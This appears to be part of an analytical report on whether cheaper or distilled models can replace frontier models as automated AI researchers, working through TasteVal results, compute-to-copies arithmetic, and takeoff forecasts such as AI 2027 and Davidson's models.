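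In the project, giving each agent a different broad direction led to faster progress and a better final score than letting all nine choose freely, because otherwise they drifted toward the same few ideas. When Claude instead wrote a long list of specific ideas for the agents to carry out, results were much worse, partly because many ideas that sounded good failed in practice. An agent with more freedom could drop such an idea after a quick test. Giving agents a fixed workflow also worked worse than giving them none. Wen and colleagues observed the effects of detailed plans and fixed workflows during development and did not test them at full scale.

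If the pattern holds, a planner for AI research should set broad directions and leave the details to the workers. Cheaper models would be a poor fit for that role, because the workers would need enough judgment to know when to abandon an idea.

### Separate researcher and coder

TasteVal comes closest to measuring how splitting planning from coding affects AI research. To check whether the split held the researcher back, Jaffe and Sherburn compared Opus 4.8 directing a second copy of itself with a single Opus 4.8 agent that did everything. Both set-ups attempted each of the eight tasks six times.

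| Set-up | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Model cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Separate researcher and coder | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | $190 |
| One agent doing both | 0.80 (0.38–1.80) | $101 |

Research quality was about the same with a single agent as with a separate coder. The single agent started roughly three times as many training runs but scored its work half as often, and it was slightly more likely to act on random changes in its score. It also used more reasoning when coding, because the separate coder ran at a lower reasoning setting.

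The split cost nearly twice as much because the developer pays for the handoffs as well as the research. The $190 includes two monitors that check the messages in each direction and another model that answers the researcher's questions about the coder's progress. Every role used the same model, so there were no savings from a cheaper model to offset these costs.

A cheap coder might make the split cheaper than the single agent. This would happen if everything except the researcher ran on a model costing a tenth as much, token use stayed the same, and the researcher accounted for less than about 48 percent of the $190. But Jaffe and Sherburn never used a cheap coder, so we don't know from their test whether the research would have been as good. They found no obvious benefit from splitting the roles between equally strong models.

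### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test would keep TasteVal's tasks and chip budget and vary the price of the model in each role.

| Researcher | Coder | What the result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Frontier | The reference for the split |
| Frontier | Cheaper | Whether cheap coding is good enough |
| Cheaper | Frontier | How much weaker research taste costs |
| Cheaper | Cheaper | Whether the two weaknesses make each other worse |
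| One frontier agent | None | Whether splitting the work pays at all |

To test the effect of distillation as well as price, the experiment should use a student with a known teacher as the cheaper model, and be repeated with the same student trained without that teacher.

The compute multiplier would capture much of the damage from a weak coder, since TasteVal counts all the chip time used by failed and repeated experiments. Faults are harder to find when the code runs and returns a believable number for the wrong experiment. To find these, an auditor would have to compare the code with the researcher's description, which TasteVal's records allow, and count how often they differ.

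The test would also have to be larger than Jaffe and Sherburn's, which could not have detected a loss of a fifth. The ratio between their two set-ups was 1.05, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.67. Detecting a loss of that size would take roughly four times as many runs, preferably on more tasks. With a frontier coder and the full 40 hours of chip time, a run costs about $290, so each row of the table would cost at most about $56,000. That is a small sum for a company that spends thousands of dollars a day on model output for its heaviest users.

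Some of the tasks should need more than one chip, because a cheap coder that handles small experiments well might still fail on code that trains a large model across thousands of chips, where each faulty run wastes far more computing.

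## How many researchers, how fast and how good

How many researchers a developer gains by switching to a cheaper model depends on how quickly each chip produces tokens and how quickly each researcher uses them. Research speeds up only if the extra researchers make up for any loss of judgment.

### From chips to copies

The number of copies a developer can run is

*N* = *C* · *r* / *v*

where *C* is the number of chips set aside for running researchers, *r* is the number of tokens each chip produces per second, and *v* is the number each copy writes per second. A cheaper model raises *r*, and the number of copies at a given speed rises in proportion.

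We can compare *v* with the human thinking speed used in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, 380 words a minute. That comes to about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or 8.4 tokens a second. At 35 tokens a second, a copy thinks about four times as fast as a person.

For *C*, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips in December 2025, with a 90 percent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Suppose OpenAI used 6 percent of that, or about 104,000 H100-equivalents, to run automated researchers.

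For *r*, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how many tokens all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips (about 3.4 million at the end of 2025) could generate if they ran Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for any one token. The calculation is based on the arithmetic and memory traffic each token requires, adjusted to match 111 real test runs, and assumes that each user gets at least 35 tokens a second.

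If each of these chips counts as 2.5 H100s, 104,000 H100-equivalents equal about 42,000 chips. The table shows how many copies of Kimi K2.6 they could run at 35 tokens a second, depending on how much text the model reads for every 1,000 tokens it writes.

| Tokens read | All GB200 and GB300 chips (tokens per second) | Copies on 6% of OpenAI's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 7 million |
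| 25,000 | 6 billion | 2.1 million |
| 128,000 | 0.5 billion | 175,000 |

Going from the shortest context to the longest reduces the population fortyfold, a larger factor than most cheaper models save per token. Agents on long research tasks carry long contexts, so the bottom rows are the relevant ones. Epoch AI treats every request as new, so a developer that kept an agent's context in memory between turns would have a larger population than the table shows.

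Kimi K2.6 is a better guide to a cheaper model than to a frontier model. Epoch AI guesses that it is much smaller than GPT-5.5 and probably larger than GPT-5.4 mini. The same chips would run fewer copies of a frontier model.

Counting copies also assumes that a token from a model does as much work as a token of human thought. Epoch AI checked this against METR's software tasks, where GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on work that takes a person an hour. At that rate, a human workday of tasks takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens instead of 240,000. A copy that writes 35 tokens a second around the clock produces about 3 million tokens a day, so it would do 0.4 to 4 human workdays of such tasks each day.

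Combining the two approaches, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's chips for running models could support about 7 million digital workers on tasks that models could already do. The 90 percent interval runs from 400,000 to about 300 million, mostly because nobody knows how many model tokens replace an hour of human work. A cheaper model that needs more steps per task loses part of its cost advantage, since the developer pays for every extra token.

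### The AI 2027 forecast

The best-known forecast of a population of automated researchers comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within three years. In its compute supplement, *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) predicts that by the end of 2027 the leading company will use 6 percent of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent model at 50 times human thinking speed. He takes that speed to be 500 words, or roughly 670 tokens, a second.

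A million copies at 670 tokens a second need 670 million tokens a second. Dean's more detailed table for 2027 gives a smaller number. The last two rows below are calculated from the others.

| | Q1 2027 | Q2 2027 | Q3 2027 | Q4 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for running researchers (H100-equivalents) | 400,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 1 million |
| Copies | 300,000 | 400,000 | 500,000 | 600,000 |
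| Tokens per second per copy | 230 | 290 | 360 | 430 |
| Model size (parameters) | 10 trillion | 10 trillion | 5 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Total tokens per second | 69 million | 116 million | 180 million | 258 million |
| Tokens per second per H100-equivalent | 173 | 193 | 225 | 258 |

The headline therefore requires about 2.6 times as many tokens as the table provides. The copies in the table generate 430 tokens a second. That is about 50 times human speed by Epoch AI's measure and about 32 times by Dean's.

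The model shrinks to a fifth of its size over the year. Dean expects "significant distillation effects" to reproduce the same abilities in much smaller models, along with rapid gains in algorithms, but does not estimate how much each contributes. He also expects the company to run a range of smaller models alongside new versions of its largest. In the table, the smaller model raises tokens per H100-equivalent by only 50%. The headline figure would require almost a fourfold rise, which is closer to what a model a fifth of the size should give.

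The forecast assumes that shrinking the model does not reduce its research ability. Dean's 2-trillion-parameter model is a "vastly superintelligent" researcher, while the 10-trillion-parameter model at the start of the year is about as good as a median human researcher. If distillation preserved coding ability but lost some research taste, the same chips would still run a million copies, but the copies would be worse researchers than the scenario requires.

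Actual compute has followed the forecast so far. Dean expected the leading company to use an average of 1 million H100-equivalents during 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI went from 386,000 at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later, or about 1 million on average. To reach Dean's 15 million by late 2027, compute would have to nearly triple each year. OpenAI quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025.

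Current chips can also produce enough tokens. With 25,000 tokens read for every 1,000 written, the Epoch AI estimate comes to about 700 tokens a second per H100-equivalent, close to the 670 required for Dean's headline claim. But each copy runs at 35 tokens a second, about a nineteenth of Dean's figure, and the model is probably much smaller than his. With 128,000 tokens read, the rate per H100-equivalent falls to about 60. Dean assumed an average context of 20,000 tokens, which is short for an agent that has been working on an experiment for days.

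### Speed costs copies

Dean's arithmetic shows why 20 million slow copies can't simply be replaced with a million fast ones. He imagines the company designing its own specialised chip, with as much processing power as 100 H100s and as much memory bandwidth as 200. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between a chip's memory and its processors. It usually limits the speed of text generation, because the chip has to read the model's parameters and every copy's stored context for each new token.

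At one extreme, a single chip holds the whole 10-trillion-parameter model:

1. At half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 5 terabytes.
2. After some space for other purposes, 11 terabytes remain, which Dean calculates is enough to store the contexts of 440 copies.
3. For each round of new tokens, the chip reads all 16 terabytes.
4. At 720 terabytes a second, it manages 45 rounds a second, so each copy writes 45 tokens a second.

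At the other extreme, the company spreads the model over ten chips and runs only ten copies. The chips must then read 5.3 terabytes each round, and together they read 7,200 terabytes a second, so each copy writes about 1,350 tokens a second.

The second arrangement makes each copy 30 times faster but runs only one copy per chip instead of 440, so the total number of tokens falls by a factor of about 15. Dean guesses that a company would choose something in between, averaging around 300,000 copies at 20 times human speed in 2027. He expects it to move towards fewer, faster copies in 2028, as the benefit of adding more copies shrinks.

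A distilled model eases this trade-off because the hardware has fewer parameters to read for each token. A developer that values speed may gain more from distillation than it would expect from the price per token.

### Why copies, speed and quality do different things

A thousand copies working in parallel can explore a thousand directions, but they often repeat each other's work, as ResearchGym's agents did, or overwrite it, as Cursor's did. Adding copies also doesn't shorten a chain of experiments in which each depends on the result of the one before.

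A faster copy can shorten only the thinking in such a chain. Jaffe and Sherburn report that the median run by a model on TasteVal lasted 48 hours, with up to 40 hours of chip time. A researcher that thought instantly would have finished about eight hours sooner, saving roughly a sixth of the time. The saving would be much larger in work that needs little chip time, such as writing code for small experiments.

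A researcher with better judgment needs fewer experiments and so spends less time waiting for chips. A cheaper model gives a developer more copies and more speed but less judgment, and this trade gets worse the more time researchers spend waiting for experiments.

### Slow corporations

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland try to estimate how much a very large and fast workforce would help. They imagine three companies with the same total compute, 10 million H100s for a year.

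| Company | Researchers and engineers | Working time | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 800 | 1 week | Nobody above today's median |
| NormalCorp | 4,000 | 1 year | Like a frontier company's staff |
| AutomatedCorp | 200,000 | 50 years | All world-class |

AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one year of work by copies that think 50 times as fast as people. The factor of 50 includes the gain from working around the clock.

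Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve far less than NormalCorp. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of the time or less. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar in size, or larger, so anyone who thinks the first step matters a great deal should expect the second to matter too, unless something makes the current workforce special. Greenblatt's best guess is that AutomatedCorp would make progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp.

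Greenblatt and Lifland themselves raise several objections, including that adding people to a large company helps less than adding them to a small one. They allow for this by making the first step a fivefold increase in staff and the second a fiftyfold one. This amounts to assuming that effective labour grows as headcount to the power of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 people, and to the power of 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000, so each step multiplies it by about three.

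Other differences are harder to adjust for. A week may be too short for people to get started, which would exaggerate SlowCorp's handicap. The best few researchers may matter far more than average ones, so losing them could hurt SlowCorp more than gaining thousands of equally good researchers would help AutomatedCorp.

Another objection is that companies have already balanced their spending between staff and chips, so losing researchers would slow them a lot but adding more would help little. Similarly, a farm with a fixed amount of land loses most of its wheat if it loses nearly all its water, but gains little from a hundred times more water. Greenblatt replies that AI research has worked with very different amounts of compute, more than 10 million times as much in 2025 as in 2012, so it is unlikely to have a narrow range in which the inputs balance. He also imagines aliens who are 50 times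 slower than people and no better than our median researchers. They could make the same objection about their own workforce, and they would be wrong if our intuition about SlowCorp is right.

The alien argument works only if we know nothing about where human researchers stand, and we know a little. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies, who were asked to imagine each employee replaced by 30 copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Most thought the main limit was how long experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already queuing for compute, so extra labour would not bring enormous gains.

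The five interviewees still expected progress to be 2 to 20 times faster, but were very uncertain. They thought that better design, fewer subtle bugs and earlier stopping could get more out of the same chips. Small experiments would gain most, because they are usually limited by how long people take to write the code. But some methods work only at large scale, so many small experiments can't always replace a big one. The interviews took place in March 2024, and Forethought warns that the sample came from its authors' contacts and probably leans towards people who expect fast progress.

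Greenblatt's guess is at the top of that range, although AutomatedCorp gets more and better labour than the interviewees' company did. Neither estimate separates the effects of the researchers' number, speed and quality. A distilled model could supply AutomatedCorp's numbers and speed without its world-class quality. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that a copy working at human speed needs about a fifth of an H100. On that much hardware, with 25,000 tokens of context, Kimi K2.6 already produces about 140 tokens a second, or 17 times human thinking speed, but it lacks the judgment of the best human researchers.

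### Ten times the copies with half the taste

A simple formula can show when more copies make up for worse judgment:

progress = *L*^*a* · (*tE*)^(1−*a*)

*L* is labour, *E* is experiment compute and *t* is research taste, which multiplies experiment compute as TasteVal's compute multiplier does. The exponent *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters compared with experiments. Raising labour by 1 percent raises the pace of progress by *a* percent. The formula is a Cobb–Douglas function, and both *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) and *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) use one to model research with people and compute as the inputs.

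Suppose a developer switches to a model that needs a tenth of the chip time, runs ten times as many copies and leaves experiment compute unchanged. Because the copies duplicate some of each other's work, they provide only √10, or about 3.16, times as much effective labour. The new model also has half the research taste.

- With *a* = 0.5, progress is 3.16^0.5 × 0.5^0.5 = 1.78 × 0.71 = 1.26 times as fast.
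- With *a* = 0.3, it is 3.16^0.3 × 0.5^0.7 = 1.41 × 0.62 = 0.87 times as fast.

In both cases, the switch roughly triples labour and halves the value of the experiments, but the result depends on the exponents. When labour and experiments count equally, the extra labour outweighs the lost experimental value, for a net gain of 26 percent. When experiments count for 70 percent, the net result is a loss of 13 percent. The two effects cancel when labour's exponent, *a*, is 0.38.

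The break-even point also depends on how much copies interfere with each other's work. The two exponents that Greenblatt and Lifland chose for small and large companies give quite different break-even points.

| Exponent on number of copies | Ten times the copies count as | Switch helps if *a* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5.0 times the labour | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times the labour | 0.38 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 times the labour | 0.50 |

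A developer that already runs hundreds of thousands of copies is probably closer to the bottom row. The result also depends on how much taste the cheaper model loses. With the middle exponent, ten times as many copies make up for a drop in taste to 0.32 of the frontier model's when *a* is 0.5, but only to 0.61 when *a* is 0.3. In both cases, ten times as many copies would not be enough for GLM 5.3, which has about a quarter of Opus 5.5's multiplier.

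The break-even formula in the opening section left out the value of extra researchers, which this formula can supply. If a developer uses 20 percent of its research chips to run researchers, the model that needs a tenth of the compute would let it keep the same number of copies and raise experiment compute by 22.5 percent. With half the taste, progress would then be 0.78 times as fast at *a* = 0.5 and 0.71 times at *a* = 0.3. Running more copies is a better use of the freed chips in both cases, but at *a* = 0.3 neither use makes up for the lost taste.

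The formula leaves out differences in implementation skill. If the cheaper model also writes buggier code, each copy supplies less labour and more experiments fail.

### Estimates of the exponent

Nobody has measured *a* directly inside a frontier company, but several published guesses imply a value. The table shows these implied values, calculated by assuming that research follows the formula. Where a guess involves extra copies, the calculation raises the number of copies to the power of 0.5, except for Greenblatt and Lifland, who use 0.3.

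| Source | Guess | Implied *a* |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini researcher | Ten times the compute would make the programme about five times faster | 0.30 |
| Forethought's interviewees | 30 copies per employee at 30 times the speed would make progress 2 to 20 times faster | 0.14–0.59 |
| Greenblatt and Lifland | AutomatedCorp would be about 20 times faster | 0.59 at most |
| Dean | The leading company will use 6% of its compute on researchers and 35% on experiments | 0.26 |

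The first guess is an offhand remark in Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* and covers a whole programme, including its large training runs. The AutomatedCorp figure is an upper limit because some of its speed-up comes from better researchers.

The exponent of 0.26 is the value of *a* that would make Dean's split of chips the best one; he does not state an exponent. A company that gains a lot from extra researchers should give them a large share of its chips, but Dean keeps the share at 6 percent because more would leave too little compute for experiments. He forecasts that experiments will use six times as much compute as researchers by late 2027, up from one and a half times in 2026. If he is right, the case for replacing the frontier model gets weaker as automation advances.

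*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the share of research spending that goes to people, data, experiments and running models among the biggest unknowns that AI companies could publish figures on. By the same reasoning, if companies divide their budgets sensibly, those shares would show roughly how much each input matters, so the published figures could replace the guesses.

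The form of the function is disputed. A Cobb–Douglas function fixes the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a developer can replace one input with another, at 1. If the elasticity is above 1, plenty of labour can make up for scarce compute, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output however much there is of the other.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how much more compute per employee the companies used as chips became cheaper relative to wages. Their first estimate was 2.58, which would make labour and compute easy to substitute. The estimate fell to −0.10 when they allowed for experiments needing more compute as frontier models grow. A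 negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

The two results have opposite implications for a cheaper model. If the same switch gives ten times the copies and half the taste, and labour and experiments have equal weight, progress is about 1.6 times as fast with an elasticity of 2.58. With an elasticity of zero, it is half as fast, because the extra copies have nothing useful to do.

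Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. They had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption weakens the second estimate most, because it implies that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed.

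### What weak judgment costs on TasteVal

TasteVal reports costs for one kind of research. An average Opus 5.5 run costs $282, of which up to $100 pays for chip time at $2.50 an hour. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that the human experts' runs cost an average of $9,123, mostly in salaries.

A researcher with half of Opus 5.5's compute multiplier would need about 80 hours of chip time to make the same progress, which adds 40 hours and $100. The table assumes that token use doubles with the length of the run and that the cheaper model takes over every role, including the coder.

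| Researcher | Chip cost | Model cost | Total | Chip hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | $100 | $182 | $282 | 40 |
| Half the multiplier, same token price | $200 | $364 | $564 | 80 |
| Half the multiplier, a tenth of the token price | $200 | $36 | $236 | 80 |

The cheap researcher saves $46 per result but takes nearly two days longer. If ten results must come in sequence, the delay adds up to more than two weeks. The saving disappears if the cheap researcher's tokens cost more than about a quarter as much as Opus 5.5's. The estimate also favors the weaker model, because the weaker models in TasteVal often stopped improving well before their 40 hours ended.

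The comparison changes quickly as experiments get larger. TasteVal uses one chip, so tokens are most of the cost. If each experiment needed two chips and the researcher wrote the same number of tokens, the run would cost $382 with Opus 5.5 and $436 with the cheap researcher. Even a free model with half the multiplier would cost more than Opus 5.5. With a thousand chips, halving the multiplier would add $100,000 to the cost of each result, and the price of the researcher's tokens would hardly matter.

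The same calculation applies to a frontier model that thinks more. When Jaffe and Sherburn required Claude Opus 5 to keep thinking while its experiments ran, it became 1.38 times as compute-efficient and the total cost rose by 53 percent. They compare this gain to 1.4 months of progress in frontier models. The 95 percent interval for the efficiency multiplier runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking might not have helped. This comparison covers only six of the eight tasks.

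If the 1.38 is right, the extra thinking saves about 11 of the 40 chip hours, worth $28, but adds roughly $140 to the bill. It would pay for itself only if each experiment used five or more chips, or if the developer valued the time saved for other reasons. A developer that wants to spend less on small experiments can use a cheaper model or have the frontier model think less. For large experiments, it should pay for the best judgment it can get.

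Developers can also cut the token bill without switching to a cheaper model. In early tests, Jaffe and Sherburn made a small change to the software around the researcher so that it reused text it had already processed. This cut the researcher's model cost about fivefold with no measurable loss of performance. A developer could make that saving with its frontier model before giving up any taste.

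## How takeoff models treat cheaper models

The previous section gave a cheaper model a fixed amount of research taste. But a developer's cheaper models keep improving, and each one matches a frontier model from some months earlier. This delay, called the capability lag, matters for forecasts of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from helping with AI research to far surpassing people. Most of these forecasts are small mathematical models that rely on huge numbers of automated researchers, and few specify whether those researchers run on the frontier model or a cheaper one.

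### How quickly a capability gets cheaper

One way to estimate the lag is to track the price of reaching a fixed level of ability. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the price of a given benchmark score was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Gundlach and colleagues at MIT FutureTech estimated a much slower rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses their figure of 1.17 log points a year for a test of graduate-level science questions, which means that the compute needed for the same score falls by a factor of about 3.2 each year.

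The estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. Epoch AI tracked the prices customers pay, which also fall when chips improve or sellers accept smaller profits. Gundlach and colleagues removed the effect of better hardware and used only open-weight models, which several companies can compete to sell. The choice of task probably matters too, since the price of an ability that only the largest models had a year ago can fall further than the price of one that small models have had for a while.

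In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) settle on software efficiency doubling every six months, both for training models and for running them. This is a compromise between two other rates. The first, an informal estimate, is that the number of tokens a dollar buys at equal performance has doubled every 3.6 months since November 2021, which they consider too fast because it includes cheaper hardware and thinner margins. The second is that the efficiency of training language models doubles about every eight months, which they consider too slow because it leaves out improvements made after the main training run.

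Each rate implies how long a developer would wait for a given level of ability to become five times cheaper.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in cost | Months until five times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 3.2 times | 16 |
| Eth and Davidson's compromise | 4 times | 14 |
| Epoch AI, slowest task | 9 times | 9 |
| Informal estimate | 10 times | 8 |
| Epoch AI, fastest task | 900 times | 3 |

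These figures cover the whole industry. OpenAI has claimed a much shorter lag between its own models, saying that GPT-6.1 Sol came close to Astra within weeks at about a fifth of the price. Kanke's experiment-writing study gives this some outside support, since the two models proposed equally many original experiments. But Sol could be close to Astra overall and still be worse at the skills that research needs most. OpenAI also set both prices, so their ratio may not match the ratio of chip time. The short lag doesn't prove that Sol learned from Astra either, because both could have benefited from the same improvements in training.

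### What a four-month lag costs

Suppose the cheaper model is as good as the frontier model of four months earlier. TasteVal gives two ways to convert this lag into a loss of research taste.

Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best models has doubled every 3.0 months. A cheaper model that lags them by four months is 1.33 doublings behind, and 2^1.33 is about 2.5, so it needs about 2.5 times as much experiment compute to reach the same result.

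The other method uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Jaffe and Sherburn find that since GPT-5.2 the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the index. If the index rises 15 points a year, losing four months of progress means losing 5 points, or 1.09 doublings, which reduces the multiplier by a factor of 2.1.

| Lag | Loss of taste, by date | Loss of taste, by index points |
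|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 months | 1.6 times | 1.5 times |
| 4 months | 2.5 times | 2.1 times |
| 6 months | 4.0 times | 3.1 times |

The columns disagree because a doubling every 3.0 months, at 4.6 points per doubling, implies that the index rises 18 points a year. The models on TasteVal evidently improved a little faster over those months than the longer-term trend.

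Both calculations assume that the cheaper model matches an older frontier model in every respect, including taste. Taste-Bench gives some reason to doubt this, since coding scores only roughly predicted judgment there. A model that trails by four months on coding benchmarks could trail by more on taste. The calculations also assume that the recent trend continues and that results on one chip carry over to frontier-scale research.

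The trend is uncertain. Jaffe and Sherburn's 95 percent interval runs from 1.7 to 5.0 months per doubling, so a four-month lag could mean falling behind by a factor of anywhere from 5.1 down to 1.7. At the pace before GPT-5.2, the factor would be only 1.2. It would also be about 1.2 on their other measure, the final score, because that has doubled every 14.6 months.

Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how many more copies the developer gets. In the previous section's formula, ten times as many copies provide about 3.2 times as much labour. With taste cut by a factor of 2.5, research goes 1.12 times as fast if labour and experiments count equally, and 0.74 times as fast if experiments count for 70 percent. The switch breaks even at a lag of about five months in the first case and about two months in the second. By this arithmetic, cheaper models would be good researchers in many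 circumstances if they lagged by weeks, but not if they lagged by half a year.

### Forecasts with one measure of AI ability

Most later forecasts build on Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric framework. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, briefly summarizes it. The framework divides AI software and hardware research into many tasks. It estimates how much more effective compute (physical compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms) an AI needs to do all of them than to do a fifth of them. The share of tasks that AI can do, the compute for running it and the compute for experiments determine the research input. Research improves software, which raises effective compute and so lets AI do more tasks.

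In that account, a single level of effective compute sets what AI can do, so cheaper models aren't represented separately, though a model that lags the frontier could be given a lower level. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) says effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so a model four months behind has about 2.2 times less of it. Suppose that going from a fifth of tasks to all of them takes 10,000 times more effective compute, with the tasks spread evenly over that range. The older model could then do about 7 percentage points fewer of the tasks. A developer could give those tasks to the frontier model and the rest to the cheaper one, so a task-based framework implies a use for mixed teams, even though it doesn't model them.

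Eth and Davidson ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up on fixed hardware once AI can do every task in AI research. They call this continued speedup a software intelligence explosion. The AI researchers in their analysis are copies of the frontier system itself. Eth and Davidson estimate that a company with enough chips to train a frontier model could already run hundreds of thousands of copies at about ten words a second each. The number grows with scale because the best use of a hundred times more training compute is a model about ten times larger trained on ten times more data. Each copy then needs ten times as much compute to run, so the training chips can run ten times as many copies.

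They allow that the first such system might be expensive to run. It might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. But they argue that running costs would fall quickly. If efficiency doubled every six months, a tenfold saving would take about 20 months. If progress sped up to a doubling every month or two, as they guess it might, it would take three to seven months. Their argument therefore includes the lag as a waiting time, though they never name it or give it a value. In a footnote, they mention distillation as one method that makes models cheaper to run but not cheaper to train.

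They also argue that new abilities have mattered far more than cheaper versions of old ones, and that AI companies tend to use the most powerful model available in their own work. That is a reason to expect developers to use the frontier model for research even when a cheaper model would let them run more copies.

Davidson and Houlden simulate what follows full automation. They begin with AI that can replace each researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Their equations are

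Ṡ = *a* · *R*^λ · *S*^(1−β)

*R* = (*bL*)^α · (*cC*)^(1−α)

*L* = *dS*

where *S* is the level of AI software, Ṡ is how fast it improves, *R* is research input, *L* is cognitive labour and *C* is compute for experiments, which stays constant. The exponent λ measures how much parallel researchers duplicate each other, β how much harder improvements become to find, and α how much labour matters. The other letters are constants. Progress accelerates if λα/β, which they call *r*, is greater than 1. Their median estimate is 1.2, in a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

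In the third equation, labour is proportional to the software level, and the same amount of labour could represent many copies of a cheaper, weaker model or a few copies of a stronger one. If a lag cut labour by a constant factor of 2.2, the pace would fall by a factor of 2.2^(λα), or about a fifth if λα were 0.3. The ratio λα/β would not change, so the lag would slow an explosion but would not affect whether one happens.

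Davidson and Houlden illustrate a large software gain with a guess from Ryan Greenblatt, the main author of the SlowCorp comparison. He thinks a million-fold increase in effective compute might give a developer 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking 4 times as fast and significantly more capable. A developer that started with 30,000 AIs as good as top experts and thinking at 30 times human speed would end up with 30 million thinking at 120 times human speed. Each would surpass the top human expert by about three times the gap between a top expert and a median one.

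The capability estimate is based on rank within a profession. Greenblatt guesses that a million-fold increase in effective compute improves this rank a hundred-million-fold. Davidson and Houlden assume that the median technical employee at a frontier company is about the thousandth best in the world, so going from median to top is a thousandfold improvement. On a log scale, Greenblatt's hundred-million-fold improvement equals 2.7 such steps.

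If six years of progress improve rank by a factor of a hundred million, as the same guess implies, four months improve it by a factor of roughly 2.8. A cheaper model four months behind a frontier model that ranked 100th in the world would rank about 280th. This drop seems small next to a 2.5-fold loss of experiment compute, but the two could be consistent if small differences in rank among the best researchers greatly affect their results.

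### Milestones that require cheap copies

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of AI 2027, includes the compute needed to run AI agents in its milestone definitions. A company has a "superhuman coder" only when it can use 5 percent of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. A "superhuman AI researcher" must meet the same conditions and also match the best human researcher. The 5 percent share is close to the 6 percent that the AI 2027 compute forecast allocates to automated researchers.

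| Milestone | Median date | Speed of progress compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 times |
| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 | 2,000 times |

Under these definitions, a model is not a superhuman coder if it codes brilliantly but costs too much to run in such numbers, or if it is cheap but falls short of the best coder. A lag before a cheap enough version arrives therefore postpones the forecast dates but can't lower the multipliers in the table. The medians are only four or five months apart, so a four-month lag would delay the forecast by roughly a whole step. The real delay would be shorter, because a few expensive copies would already be speeding up research while the developer worked on the cheap version.

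Distillation looks more useful for building a superhuman coder than a superhuman AI researcher. A superhuman coder needs skill at implementation, which Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to master before it masters choosing experiments, partly because programs are easier to check. They estimate that such coders would speed up coding about a hundredfold but overall progress only fivefold, because the developer would still wait for experiments and for people to decide what to try next. A superhuman AI researcher needs the best human's research taste in every cheap copy. A distilled model that kept its teacher's coding ability but lost half its research taste could therefore qualify as a superhuman coder but not as a superhuman AI researcher.

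Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, or very nearly one. The chance should be lower if the first model cheap enough to qualify is distilled, since the frontier model it came from would reach the necessary research taste first. They acknowledge that the whole forecast relies heavily on intuition, so this correction is well within its margin of error.

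### Research taste as a separate skill

The AI Futures Model replaced that forecast in December 2025. Its coding stage ends when AI can do all of a company's coding. After that, the pace depends increasingly on research taste, because faster coding helps less once a shortage of chips delays experiments. In the next stage, AI's taste catches up with the best human researcher's, and in the last stage, AI improves itself without people.

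The fastest takeoffs in the simulations usually involve a "taste-only singularity", in which each doubling of AI capability takes less time than the one before because of better research taste alone. This happens if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. In the project's overview of the forecast, one AI at each stage supplies both the labour and the taste, with no separate cheaper model.

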